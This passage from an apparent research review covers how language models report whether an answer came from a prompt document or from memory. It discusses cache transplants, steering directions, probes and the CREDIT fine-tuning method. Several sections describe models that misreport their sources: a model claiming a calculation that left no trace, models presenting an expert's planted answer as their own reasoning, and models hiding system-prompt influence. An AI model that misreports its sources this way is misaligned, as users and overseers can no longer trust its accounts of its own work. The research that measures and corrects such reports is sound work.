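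The removal test used by Zhou and colleagues can mislead when the model infers its answer. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that combine several facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. They first checked that each model knew every fact it needed to recall. The three large open models they report in detail combined two remembered facts correctly only 37–64% of the time. When the prompt supplied both facts, under invented names, the same models were right every time.

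Suppose a model is asked when the director of *Jaws* was born, and the prompt includes a document stating that Steven Spielberg directed the film. The model may already know this and also know that Spielberg was born in 1946, yet fail to combine the two facts without the document. Removing the document would then change the answer, so it would count as influential even though it added no fact the model lacked. It is unclear whether the model should credit the document in this case. A model that can write out its steps would probably have less trouble combining the facts, so the problem is likely to be worst for short answers given immediately.

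Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, built questions like the hotel example, splitting a chain of facts between the prompt and the weights. They also studied a third way of supplying facts, in which a second network reads a document and turns it into a temporary change to the weights of the main model, Qwen3-8B. They traced the main failures to this third route, which didn't combine reliably with either the prompt or the original weights. They didn't ask the model to report its sources.

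The third route, the weight change, would make a source report harder to word as well as harder to get right. Zheng and colleagues tested 3,268 conflicts on questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. In each, they put one false statement in the prompt and supplied a different one through the weight change. The model followed the prompt in 57% of cases, the weight change in 27% and its original knowledge in 9%. The answers in the 27% came from a supplied document that wasn't in the context as text, so labeling their source "context" or "knowledge" would mislead a user who wanted to find it.

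### Whether models describe their own steps correctly

A model's claim that it worked out an answer can be correct even when its explanation of the method is wrong. Anthropic found this when studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model approximates the sum while another computes the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

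Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. It had to find its own method of adding within a single prediction step, but it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written. If so, the model would probably give the same account whatever method it had used, and the account would be evidence of how people explain addition in the training data.

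As a report of where the answer came from, though, the explanation was roughly right. The model implied that it had calculated the answer, and it had. In Anthropic's other example, the model seems wrong even about the source. Asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claims to have run a calculation when the researchers can find no trace of one. This is weaker evidence than the addition case, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it could have missed a calculation.

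The schoolbook explanation may also be closer to the truth for other models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the language models it examined add largely digit by digit, with separate groups of components for units, tens and hundreds, and probably a further mechanism for carrying. Such a model could give the same explanation as Claude and be more accurate, so nobody can judge the explanation from its wording alone. Studying the mechanism takes much more work than removing a sentence from a prompt. Anthropic estimates a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words.

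Explanations are easier to test when the researcher has planted a cause. Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) added a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. In three open models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then continued the conversation with "Why did you choose (X)? Because" and let the model complete the explanation. Three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

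These explanations present a borrowed answer as the model's own inference, when the user needs to know that it was borrowed. The wording of the question is probably a large part of the reason. Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, readily credited self-described professors, often wrongly, when Zhou and colleagues asked what its answer relied on. The experiments differ in other ways too, but "Why did you choose (X)? Because" invites reasons in favour of X, and a person who had followed an expert might also respond with such reasons. The low rates show that models seldom volunteer the source in such an explanation, but they are weak evidence that the models couldn't name it.

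Eftekharizadeh points out that a missing acknowledgement doesn't show how the model produced the explanation either. The model may have built a plausible argument from the question and its answer without using the expert's statement, or the statement may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. The text could be identical in both cases. Eftekharizadeh tried to separate them by altering the part of one model's internal state that seemed to represent the expert's choice. This shifted what the model was likely to write next, but a control alteration, built in the same way from scrambled labels, produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of the shift didn't depend on which option the expert had named.

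## How a source report is produced inside the model

Afendulev and colleagues had more success than Eftekharizadeh in changing what a model reports by altering its internal state. Their task is simpler, since the model only has to reply "context" or "knowledge". In their October 2026 preprint, they mostly intervene after the model has answered and before they ask it about the source. The answer is fixed by then, so they can test which part of the stored state the report depends on.

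### The key-value cache

A language model splits text into tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, it computes two lists of numbers for the token, a key and a value, that it can use when it processes later tokens. For each later token, it computes another list, the query, and compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far. It then adds up their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. Write $q_t$ for the query of token $t$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the key and value of token $j$, and $n$ for the length of a key. The result is

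$$
o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{n})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{n})}
$$

A token's key affects how much weight the token gets, and its value is the information it passes on. Neither changes when more text arrives, so the software stores both in a key-value cache instead of computing them again.

The cache holds information about each word's context as well as the word itself. In the question "What is the capital of France?", the word "France" has the same key and value in the first layer whatever came before it. In later layers, its key and value depend partly on the earlier text, so they differ between a conversation that began with a document about France and one that began with a sentence about snow. When a user asks where the answer came from, the model can therefore draw on the document, its weights, and the state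 it built up while reading the original question and writing the answer.

Three hypotheses could explain how the model arrives at its report. It may reread the document to check whether it contains the answer. It may compare the answer with its own knowledge and report "context" if it believes the answer is false. Or it may use a source trace, which is information about the answer's source that the model stored in its cache while answering.

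Even before any intervention, the model's reports are hard to explain with the judging hypothesis. "Paris" fits the model's knowledge equally well whether the document is about France or Canada, yet the model reports "context" with the France document and "knowledge" with the Canada document. Rereading would explain both reports.

### Changing the document after the answer

To test rereading, the researchers changed the document's part of the cache and left the rest alone. They used the 155 candidate facts described earlier and four open models (OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B). The seven documents for each fact have the same number of tokens, so every later token has the same position in each run, which lets the researchers copy cache entries between runs.

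In one test, a model reads that the capital of France is Tokyo and answers "Tokyo". The researchers then delete the document's entries, or replace them with those of an irrelevant document, and ask for the source of the answer. All four models still answered "context" every time. In the reverse test, a model answered "Paris" from memory, and the researchers then inserted a document naming Paris as the capital. The model still reported "knowledge" every time.

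The models had access to the replacement documents, since every model quoted the new document in every eligible run when the researchers asked for a quotation. The models could have compared their answers with the new document, but their reports didn't depend on that comparison. Deleting the document is a slightly weaker test, because Qwen3-32B could reconstruct the missing document from its own answer in 26% of cases.

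A user can't repeat this experiment by deleting a document from a chat and sending the conversation again, because the software will normally recompute the later entries without the document's influence. In the experiment, the model didn't need the document when it reported the answer's source, because the entries for the question and answer still reflected it.

### Moving the state from one run to another

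The researchers next paired runs in which the model gave the same answer to the same question after reading different documents. In one pair, the model answered "Paris" once after a document that names Paris and once after a sentence about snow. The researchers copied the keys and values of the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the second run's document in place.

The report followed the copied state in 100% of eligible pairs, for all four models and in both directions. After the copying, a model reported "context" when its document was about snow and "knowledge" when its document named Paris. Copying the state from another run with the same kind of document changed no reports.

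Neither rereading nor judging alone can explain this, because the document, the answer and the model's weights were the same before and after the transplant. The result also held for longer text. With Wikipedia paragraphs from the DynamicQA dataset, 97.2–100% of reports followed the transplanted state.

Some transplants changed both the source report and how the model processed its document. In 77% of cases where Qwen3-8B received the question's state from a run with an irrelevant document, it went on to write that its own document didn't mention the subject.

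The researchers avoided the problem by using a neutral sentence for the other run. The model had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", and the researchers replaced only the question's state. In 97% of these runs, Qwen3-8B reported "knowledge" but could still find "Tokyo" in the document.

Most of the trace seems to form before the model writes its answer. When the answers were identical, transplanting only the question's state changed 75–100% of reports in three of the models, while transplanting only the answer's state changed at most 3%. The effect was less consistent in OLMo-3.1-32B, where transplanting only the question's state changed 100% of reports from "context" to "knowledge" but only 30% from "knowledge" to "context".

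The researchers' "question" includes the formatting tokens just before the answer, and the model chooses the first word of its answer at the last of these. So by then the state could record that the document contains an answer, or that the model is about to take its answer from there. In their study of citations, Van Dort and Heuss also found that the state at a word in the question influenced whether the model cited the document.

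When Qwen3-32B had falsely answered "Tokyo", replacing the question's state with that from a neutral run changed only 26% of its reports to "knowledge". The model may infer that an answer it believes to be false came from the document, so judging could contribute in such cases. Afendulev and colleagues rule out rereading and judging as complete explanations, but allow for a mixture of mechanisms.

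### Steering the report

A transplant replaces the whole state of the question and answer. To find the part that matters, the researchers looked for a consistent difference between runs with a document that states the answer and runs with an irrelevant one. They averaged this difference over many facts:

$$
d_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_i \left( \bar V^{\,\text{true}}_{\ell,i} - \bar V^{\,\text{irrelevant}}_{\ell,i} \right), \qquad V'_\ell = V_\ell \pm \alpha\, d_\ell
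$$

Here $\bar V_{\ell,i}$ is the average value vector in layer $\ell$ for fact $i$, and $d_\ell$ is the resulting direction. The researchers compute one direction for the question and another for the answer. Adding $d_\ell$ makes the state more like one produced with a supporting document, and subtracting it does the opposite. The strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to the average difference between the two kinds of run.

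They fitted the directions on some kinds of facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested them on others, such as painters and inventors. They did this only with the two smaller models. The table shows how many reports changed, with OLMo-3-7B first and Qwen3-8B second in each cell.

| Document | Report changes to | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | context | 42.6% / 4.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
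| Neutral sentence | context | 12.8% / 0% | 88.5% / 2.4% | 100% / 100% |
| False fact | knowledge | 0% / 12.5% | 60.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| True fact | knowledge | 0% / 0% | 46.6% / 96.6% | 98.9% / 100% |

Random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths. Steering with the fitted directions did not disrupt the rest of the conversation where the researchers checked. After steering at $\alpha = 3$, a model could repeat its answer "Tokyo", quote the document that named Tokyo, and still report that the answer came from its own knowledge.

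But $\alpha = 3$ is three times the average difference between real runs, and few reports changed at $\alpha = 1$. Steering alone therefore shows that this direction can control the report, but not that the model normally relies on it. To address this, a further experiment used only amounts that occurred in real runs.

The researchers started with a full transplant, which always changed the report. They then restored the part of each vector that lay along the fitted direction to its original amount. If $v_D$ is the value vector from the donor run, $v_R$ the one from the recipient and $u$ the fitted direction scaled to length one, the edited vector is

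$$
v = v_D - \langle v_D, u\rangle u + \langle v_R, u\rangle u
$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how much of a vector lies along $u$. Together with a similar edit to the keys, this edit cut the share of changed reports from 100% to 1.1% in OLMo and to zero in Qwen. In the opposite experiment, copying only the parts along the fitted directions and leaving the rest unchanged changed 97.9% of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's.

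The researchers also restored a different part of the vectors, chosen to account for a similar amount of the difference between runs, and 94.7–100% of reports still changed, so the size of the change to the state can't alone explain the result. The fitted value directions made up 12–16% of the squared difference between two runs' value vectors, and the fitted key directions made up 25–36% of the squared difference between their key vectors. The model's report therefore depended on a fairly small part of what the document had changed.

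Keys and values both mattered. When the researchers transplanted both but restored only the values, half of OLMo's reports and a third of Qwen's still changed. They didn't check whether the models could still repeat the answer and quote the document after the joint edits, so those edits may have had other effects.

### Steering the answer itself

Afendulev and colleagues also applied the fitted directions while the model was reading the question and writing the answer, to test whether the state that determines the report also affects which source the model uses. They gave the model a false document so that its answer would show which source it had used. They always steered toward the source that the instruction did not favour.

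| Steering towards | OLMo-3-7B answers switched | Qwen3-8B answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 71% | 51% |
| Document | 85% | 73% |

Steering along random directions switched 24% of OLMo's answers towards the document, but at most 4.1% of answers in every other case. Up to 9.3% of steered answers contained neither the document's answer nor the remembered one.

This is the best evidence that the trace is related to which source the model uses. But part of the result would be expected even if the direction represented only whether the document contained an answer. If steering made the document seem irrelevant, a model told to use any relevant document would answer from memory. The switches towards the document are harder to explain this way, because the document already contained an answer. The model had been told that the document might be wrong and to prefer its own knowledge, but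 steering still made it follow the document.

### What the trace may record

The source trace may encode what evidence the document contains, whether the model used that evidence, or both. Afendulev and colleagues fitted their main direction by comparing documents that stated the answer with documents that didn't, so the comparison mixes the two. They also fitted a direction to the runs described earlier, in which the false document stayed the same and the instruction changed.

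The resulting direction for the answer's values was similar to the original but not the same, with an average cosine of about 0.57 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Steering only the answer's values with the new direction at $\alpha = 3$ changed all of Qwen's reports on false documents to "knowledge", and 72% of OLMo's. But the answer had changed along with the instruction, so the new direction could still reflect whether the answer was in the document.

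The researchers kept only runs with the expected answer and report, so they can explain how a model produces reports that are correct by their labels, but not why it produces wrong ones. A model might give a wrong report because its trace was wrong, or because it guessed without using the trace.

The experiments also used one wording of the source question, allowed two replies, and turned off Qwen's written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing before it reports could compare its answer with the document. Asking "Is your answer in the document?" would presumably also produce a report based on the document's current text, since the models could still quote it.

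### Is the information missing or unsaid?

When a model gives a wrong source report, it may lack the information it needs, or it may have the information but not report it. Researchers can investigate this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal activations. If the probe can identify the source when the model's report is wrong, the information is present in the activations, but the model may still be unable to use it in a report.

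In an early study of this kind, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement followed by an unfinished version of the true one, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". As in other knowledge conflicts, the continuation showed whether the model was using the prompt or its training. They trained probes on some kinds of relation and tested them on others, with equal numbers of answers from each source.

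The best probe predicted the source correctly 87% of the time. It used the 15th layer of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, at the last token before the answer. Probes on the first token of the prompt were right only about half the time, as expected, because the model had not yet processed the false statement.

The models were about to write either the false answer from the prompt or the one they remembered from training, so the probe may have detected which answer was coming. That would be enough to predict the source when the two answers conflict, but not when the prompt and training lead to the same answer.

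In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, an October 2026 preprint, Yu, Xing and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 120 questions twice, once with a passage that supported its remembered answer and once with the passage edited to support a false one. With the edited passage, the model gave the passage's answer 75 times, its remembered answer 37 times and another answer 8 times. The researchers measured how far the edit had shifted the model's internal state and tried to predict whether it would follow the passage or its memory.

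They scored the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a detector that gives each case a score $s$, and for randomly chosen cases $m$ from memory and $c$ from context,

$$
\text{AUROC} = P(s_m > s_c) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_m = s_c)
$$

The size of the movement had an AUROC of 0.960, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers did better, at 0.992. So in a conflict, the internal measurement did not improve on looking at the answer the model was about to give.

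Yu and colleagues also projected the movement onto its main direction, which predicted the choice poorly, with an AUROC of 0.593. But steering along that direction switched 24 of 110 remembered answers to the passage's answer, while a change of the same size based on magnitude alone switched none. If this is right, how well a signal predicts a model's behaviour may not show whether changing that signal would alter the behaviour. High probe accuracy would then be weak evidence about what determines a source report.

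The steering result needs an independent check. The main comparison covers 120 questions for Llama and 87 for a Qwen model, but all twelve confidence intervals have the same width to within rounding. The widths would normally vary more when the number of questions differs.

### Probes when only one source has the answer

Boer and colleagues avoided conflicts by making only one source available, as described earlier. Their probe combines the model's activations from all layers and turns the result into a probability that the answer came from memory:

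$$
\bar h = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h + b)
$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation in layer $\ell$, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the probe sets the weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer, the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The probes gave most weight to layers somewhat above the middle of the model.

A slightly more complex version of this probe reached the F1 score of up to 0.96 by reading the activations at the last token of the name. At the first token the model generated, before it had written out the name, the probes still scored 0.91 to 0.93. They also classified at least 94% of cases correctly on two outside sets of questions, one with passages and the other without. This test is easier, because a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting a passage.

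Other tests show that the probe did more than that. When the researchers paired an irrelevant passage with a question the model could answer from memory, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory. The probe was less reliable when an unrelated passage happened to contain the correct answer. In those cases, the version in the formula scored 0.724, and the more complex version scored 0.541, which is close to chance.

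The drop suggests that the probe relied partly on whether the answer appeared in the prompt. If it had detected only where the answer came from, the drop should have been smaller. Both cues worked equally well in the probe's training data, because the passages for remembered names never mentioned those names. The probe is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the source trace.

### When the document and memory agree

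Abbas and colleagues tested the harder case, in which a passage gives a number that the model may also remember. They looked at the model's output probabilities at the exact token where it wrote the number. One measure was the probability of the number. Another was the entropy of the model's prediction,

$$
H = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)
$$

where the sum runs over every token $x$ that could come next. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem possible. The researchers took each measure with the passages in the prompt and again without them. They then tested how well it separated claims from memory from claims that came from the passages, using the labels from their substitution method.

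The table gives the AUROC for five of the six models. The smallest model had only six claims from memory, which is too few to interpret its AUROC by itself.

| Measure | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, with passages | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Entropy, with passages | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Probability, without passages | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
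| Entropy, without passages | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Change in entropy | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

With the passages present, both measures carried almost no information about the source. The change in entropy between the two conditions had a mean AUROC of 0.79 across all six models.

This is because the passages make the model nearly certain of a number, even one it didn't already know. Without them, it is confident only if it remembers the number.

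The contrast therefore mainly measures what the model knew beforehand. In these five models, entropy without the passages does about as well by itself. But a model that knows a date may still take it from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages for most of the claims it could have answered from memory. The contrast works less well on those claims, where either source could have supplied the answer and a reader most needs to know which one did. Its AUROC was 0.651 there, compared with 0.812 among claims the model couldn't produce by itself.

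It also requires knowing which number to inspect. Scoring every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B instead lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668. A practical detector would face this harder task.

Abbas and colleagues worked out whether such a detector would be worth using to flag claims as remembered. Let $c$ be the cost of missing a remembered claim divided by the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile only if

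$$
\text{precision} > \frac{1}{1 + c}
$$

where precision is the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. If the two errors are equally costly, precision has to exceed 0.5, but the best the detector achieved was 0.45. If missing a remembered claim is three times as costly, the threshold falls to 0.25. The detector then reduced the total cost by 32% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by no more than 7.4% for any other model.

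### Why probes succeed where output probabilities fail

An F1 score of 0.96 and an AUROC near 0.5 seem to contradict each other. The difference is more likely to come from the cases each group chose than from the measures or the models. The gap is much too large to be explained by the different measures, and both groups used versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Study | Where the answer could come from | What else could reveal the source |
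|---|---|---|
| Tighidet and colleagues | Context and memory, which disagree | Which answer the model is about to give |
| Boer and colleagues | Only context or only memory | Whether the name is in the passage, and whether the model already knew it |
| Abbas and colleagues | The passages, and often memory too, which agree | Mainly whether the model already knew the number |

In the first two studies, a detector can identify the source of an answer using cues that are easier to detect than origin itself. Abbas and colleagues remove most of those cues. They seem to have measured probabilities with the original, accurate passages in the prompt. If they had used the altered passages, the probability of the original number would have separated the two groups almost by definition. But their label depends on what the model did in a separate run, after they had changed the number. The detector therefore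 has to predict what the model would do when the two sources disagree, using a run in which they agree.

Another difference is that Boer and colleagues used the model's internal activations, while Abbas and colleagues used only its output probabilities. Activations can contain information that has no effect on the next token. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the model's state during generation is the wrong thing for a detector to use. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence, and they acknowledge that they ran no methods based on hidden states.

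In the cache transplants, the stored states for "Paris" differed enough between runs to determine the report, which shows that they carry some information about the document even when the answer is the same. But this is an easier case than two runs with the same accurate passage, because only one document in each pair stated the answer.

A direct test would apply a probe to the claims that Abbas and colleagues collected. It would use accurate passages and cases where the model gave the number in the passage. The label would be whether the model still gave that number after the passage was edited. If the probe did well among numbers the model already knew, it would be detecting something beyond prior knowledge. None of these papers reports such a test.

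### Looking for signs of training exposure

An earlier preprint from the same group as the October one, published in May 2026 and also titled *The Attribution Blind Spot*, takes a different approach to agreeing answers. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal state with and without a passage to try to predict whether the passage was in its training data, reasoning that a model can recite a passage from memory only if it was trained on it. Across nine open models, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, while simpler methods based on the text's probability reached at most 0.60.

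A model that saw an answer during training may be able to recall it, but it may still read the answer from the passage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to identify the source of any single answer.

Their labels for exposure are also doubtful. They counted Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as training data and passages from after February 2018 as unseen. The models came out in 2024, so they could easily have trained on the later passages too. The detector may have picked up differences between older and newer articles.

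The group's October paper checked the idea with better labels. The exact order of the training data is public for five small Pythia models, so the researchers knew which texts each model had already processed. Their main measure had an AUROC of only 0.505 to 0.510, indistinguishable from chance. A test on a larger model, OLMo-2, gave 0.508, but the test was too small to detect a weak effect reliably. These results make the earlier scores poor evidence of a memory trace, though they aren't a strict refutation because the models and the exact measure differ from those in the May paper.

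### What a model could have reported

Whether missing information explains a failed source report depends partly on what the model is asked to report. The models that Afendulev and colleagues tested had enough information in the cache to report whether the document contained the answer, and they used it. A model asked whether its answer depended on the document needs to know what it would have answered without the document.

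Qwen3-8B seems to have some information about where its answers come from that it leaves out of its source reports, since Zhou and colleagues learned more by asking it whether it knew an answer than from those reports. This doesn't require a stored record of the source, because a model could assess its knowledge afresh when asked. There is still no good evidence that the model keeps a record of which source it used when both training and the prompt could have supplied the answer.

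## Training models to report what influenced their answers

Training can improve a model's reports of its sources even if the model keeps no record of them. Researchers can use the removal test to work out the right report for each answer, then train the model to give that report. Zhou and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a method called CREDIT (Counterfactual Relabeling for Dependence on Information Training).

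### From a rerun to a training example

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that they think it's Sydney but aren't sure. The model reasons about the question, answers "Sydney", and ends by reporting that it relied on nothing.

The researchers then ask the question four more times without the suggestion, and the model answers "Canberra" every time. Under the removal rule, this means the suggestion influenced the original answer, so the closing line is wrong. They replace that line with "RELIED ON: your suggested answer (Sydney)" and a statement that the model wouldn't have given that answer without the suggestion. They leave the model's reasoning and answer unchanged. They then fine-tune the model (train it further) to make it more likely to give the corrected response to the same prompt.

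The wrong answer stays in the example because CREDIT trains the model's report, not its answer. If the user had suggested Canberra and the model had given that answer in all four reruns, the new line would be "RELIED ON: none", even though the model's answer matched the user's suggestion.

The training examples don't need human labels, but each model needs its own set, because a suggestion that sways one model may not sway another. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 27,498 examples, which covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. They kept every example where this material influenced the answer and, for each of those, at most two where it didn't, because a model trained mostly on examples labeled "none" could learn to give that answer every time. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

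### How much the reports improved

The main test used 105 trivia questions that weren't in the training data, each with a correct and a wrong suggestion from a hesitant user. The researchers measured influence again for each trained model, because training can change which suggestions a model adopts. The last column covers only answers that agreed with the suggestion.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy, agreeing answers |
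|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.68 → 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | after training: 0.77 |

The last column is the better evidence, because crediting every suggestion that matches the answer can score up to 0.89 overall but only 0.50 on agreeing answers. The trained models therefore did more than compare their answer with the user's.

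Two further training runs of Qwen3-8B scored 0.87 and 0.90. Qwen3-14B's improvement was borderline on this small test, but its score rose from 0.74 to 0.88 on 500 new questions. The new questions are also a fairer test of DeepSeek-R1-7B, which the researchers chose partly because it did badly on the original 105. Its score on the new questions rose from 0.57 to 0.88.

On the 1,708 questions that the commercial models answered, all four trained models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.5, the best commercial model. About half of those questions came from TruthfulQA, which CREDIT never uses for training. The comparison shows what training can add, but the commercial models received only an instruction and might improve as much with the same training.

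How useful a trained model's reports are to a user depends on how often suggestions influence its answers. On the 1,708 questions, the trained Qwen3-8B reported being influenced by 68% of the suggestions that did influence it and 10% of those that didn't. About seven in ten of these reports of influence were right (roughly 615 correct and 240 false), but suggestions influenced more than a quarter of this model's responses. If a model had the same error rates but suggestions influenced only 8% of its responses, as with GPT-5.5, little more than a third of its reports of influence would be right.

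CREDIT leaves most of the suggestions' influence on answers in place. When the suggestion was wrong, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 59% of the time before training and 57% after. DeepSeek-R1-7B did become harder to mislead on the 500 new questions, where wrong suggestions overturned 51% of its correct answers before training and 40% after.

### What produced the improvement

The models might have improved just by learning to write a clear closing line or roughly how often to name the user. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same responses but gave each one the closing line of another example chosen at random. The model then credited 22% of influential suggestions and 22% of the others, for a score of 0.50. It had learned the format and had learned to credit the user sometimes, but not when to do so. It must therefore matter that each closing line reflects the reruns of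 its own response.

The gain doesn't come from untrained models misunderstanding the instruction either. The stricter wording described earlier told models to write "none" if they would have given the same answer anyway. Trained models given the ordinary instruction still beat untrained models given the stricter one by 0.13 to 0.33. Even with the stricter wording, untrained Qwen3-14B credited 46% of the suggestions that hadn't influenced its answers in the main test, along with 97% of those that had.

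Labels from a single rerun worked nearly as well as labels from four, scoring 0.83 instead of 0.86, a difference that could be due to chance. Training only on the final answer and its closing line scored 0.88, so the model didn't need to learn new reasoning. Training on the closing line alone failed because the model wrote no answer in 109 of 120 responses.

The trained reports also contain more than the model's opinion of what it knows. Asking untrained Qwen3-8B whether it knew the answer revealed more than its source reports did. On agreeing answers from the two larger question sets, CREDIT scored 0.11 to 0.17 higher than asking the model whether it knew the answer, for each of the three models compared.

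### Why an acknowledgement in the reasoning didn't reach the answer

In 2025, Miles Turpin and colleagues proposed a different kind of training, verbalization fine-tuning, which teaches a model to acknowledge in its reasoning what influenced its answer. Zhou and colleagues adapted it for Qwen3-8B, using the same responses as CREDIT. When a suggestion had influenced the answer, they added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the suggestion "is shaping my answer here", but did not change the closing line.

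This is the model mentioned at the start, whose balanced accuracy was 0.74 in its reasoning and 0.50 in its final answer. After training, it reported 80% of the influential suggestions in its reasoning, but also wrongly reported 32% of the others as influential. It reported none of the influential suggestions in its final answer.

The training examples may partly explain this. In 59% of the influential ones, the original closing line read "none", so the model was learning to acknowledge an influence in one place and deny it in the closing line. Those denials can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers repeated the training with the closing line excluded, the reasoning scored 0.73 and the final answer still scored 0.50.

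The remaining explanation is that the training didn't reward the model for making the two statements agree. Untrained Qwen3-8B almost never credited a hesitant user, and this behavior seems to have persisted in the part of the response that the training didn't correct. Moving the added sentence to the point where the reasoning first mentioned the suggestion barely helped, with a score of 0.52 in the final answer. However, the result comes from one model, and the researchers didn't trace what happened inside it.

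CREDIT can create the reverse mismatch. It corrects the closing line but not the draft in the reasoning, and the share of drafts that the closing line contradicts rose from 2% to 26%. In the earlier Monopoly example, the trained model's reasoning attributed the answer to its own knowledge of the game, but its closing line falsely credited the user.

### Information the model wasn't trained to report

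A model trained only on user suggestions might learn to report whatever its answers depend on, or only to recognise and name users. The results for Qwen3-8B suggest the latter. The table gives balanced accuracy on the main test questions.

| Information in the prompt | Untrained | Trained on suggestions only | Full CREDIT | In CREDIT's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 | Yes |
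| Search result | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Verified-answer tag | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 | No |
| User claiming expertise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | No |
| Answer key in system prompt | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 | No |

When the model was trained only on suggestions, its score for search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. It had learned to name "your suggested answer" or nothing, and in a separate set of questions it wrote "none" for 63 of 75 search results that had influenced its answers. Training on one kind of information can therefore worsen a model's reports about other kinds.

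Full CREDIT improved reports about two kinds of information it had never covered, but some of the improvement depended on wording. The 0.24 gain for the tag drops to 0.13 if copying the tag counts as naming the source. With a differently worded tag, the gain was only 0.04, partly because the untrained model already did better with that wording. The corresponding gain for claimed expertise was 0.08.

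FaithEval, the source of the science passages described earlier, is a harder test because its passages are longer than those used in training. CREDIT raised the FaithEval score from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 over three training runs. Most of the gain came from fewer false attributions, which fell from 65% to 21–38%, while the models still credited most of the passages that did influence them. Training on suggestions alone lowered the score to 0.56.

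CREDIT trained the three main models on one source at a time, but their scores also rose when two sources in the prompt gave conflicting answers, from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. On the sources whose answer the model gave, scores rose from 0.48–0.56 to 0.69–0.74. Despite the higher average, the Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8–9% of the cases where it was the influential source. Adding about 5,500 training examples with two sources raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's overall score to 0.82 but didn't raise either Qwen model's.

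Training hardly improved how often the models credited notes in the system prompt. When such a note stated a wrong answer as context, the trained Qwen3-8B nearly always followed it, answering correctly 1% of the time, but credited it in only 2% of the cases where the note influenced its answer. Naming system prompts in the instruction again made little difference. The training data contained no such notes, so an obvious next experiment would be to add some and test whether the models merely lacked examples or have a stronger tendency not to mention their system prompts.

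### The errors that remain

The trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 responses, or about one in six, across user suggestions and the other five kinds of information. Of these errors, 197 were omissions and 142 were false attributions. Annotators examined 50 of each.

In 32 of the 50 omissions, the model presented an influenced answer as its own knowledge. The answer was wrong in 18 of these 32 cases. In its reasoning, the model typically argued for the suggested answer and then concluded that it was correct. For example, when asked what an antitussive treats, the model accepted the suggested answer, allergies, because allergies can cause a dry cough. A user who reads "none" after such an answer would mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

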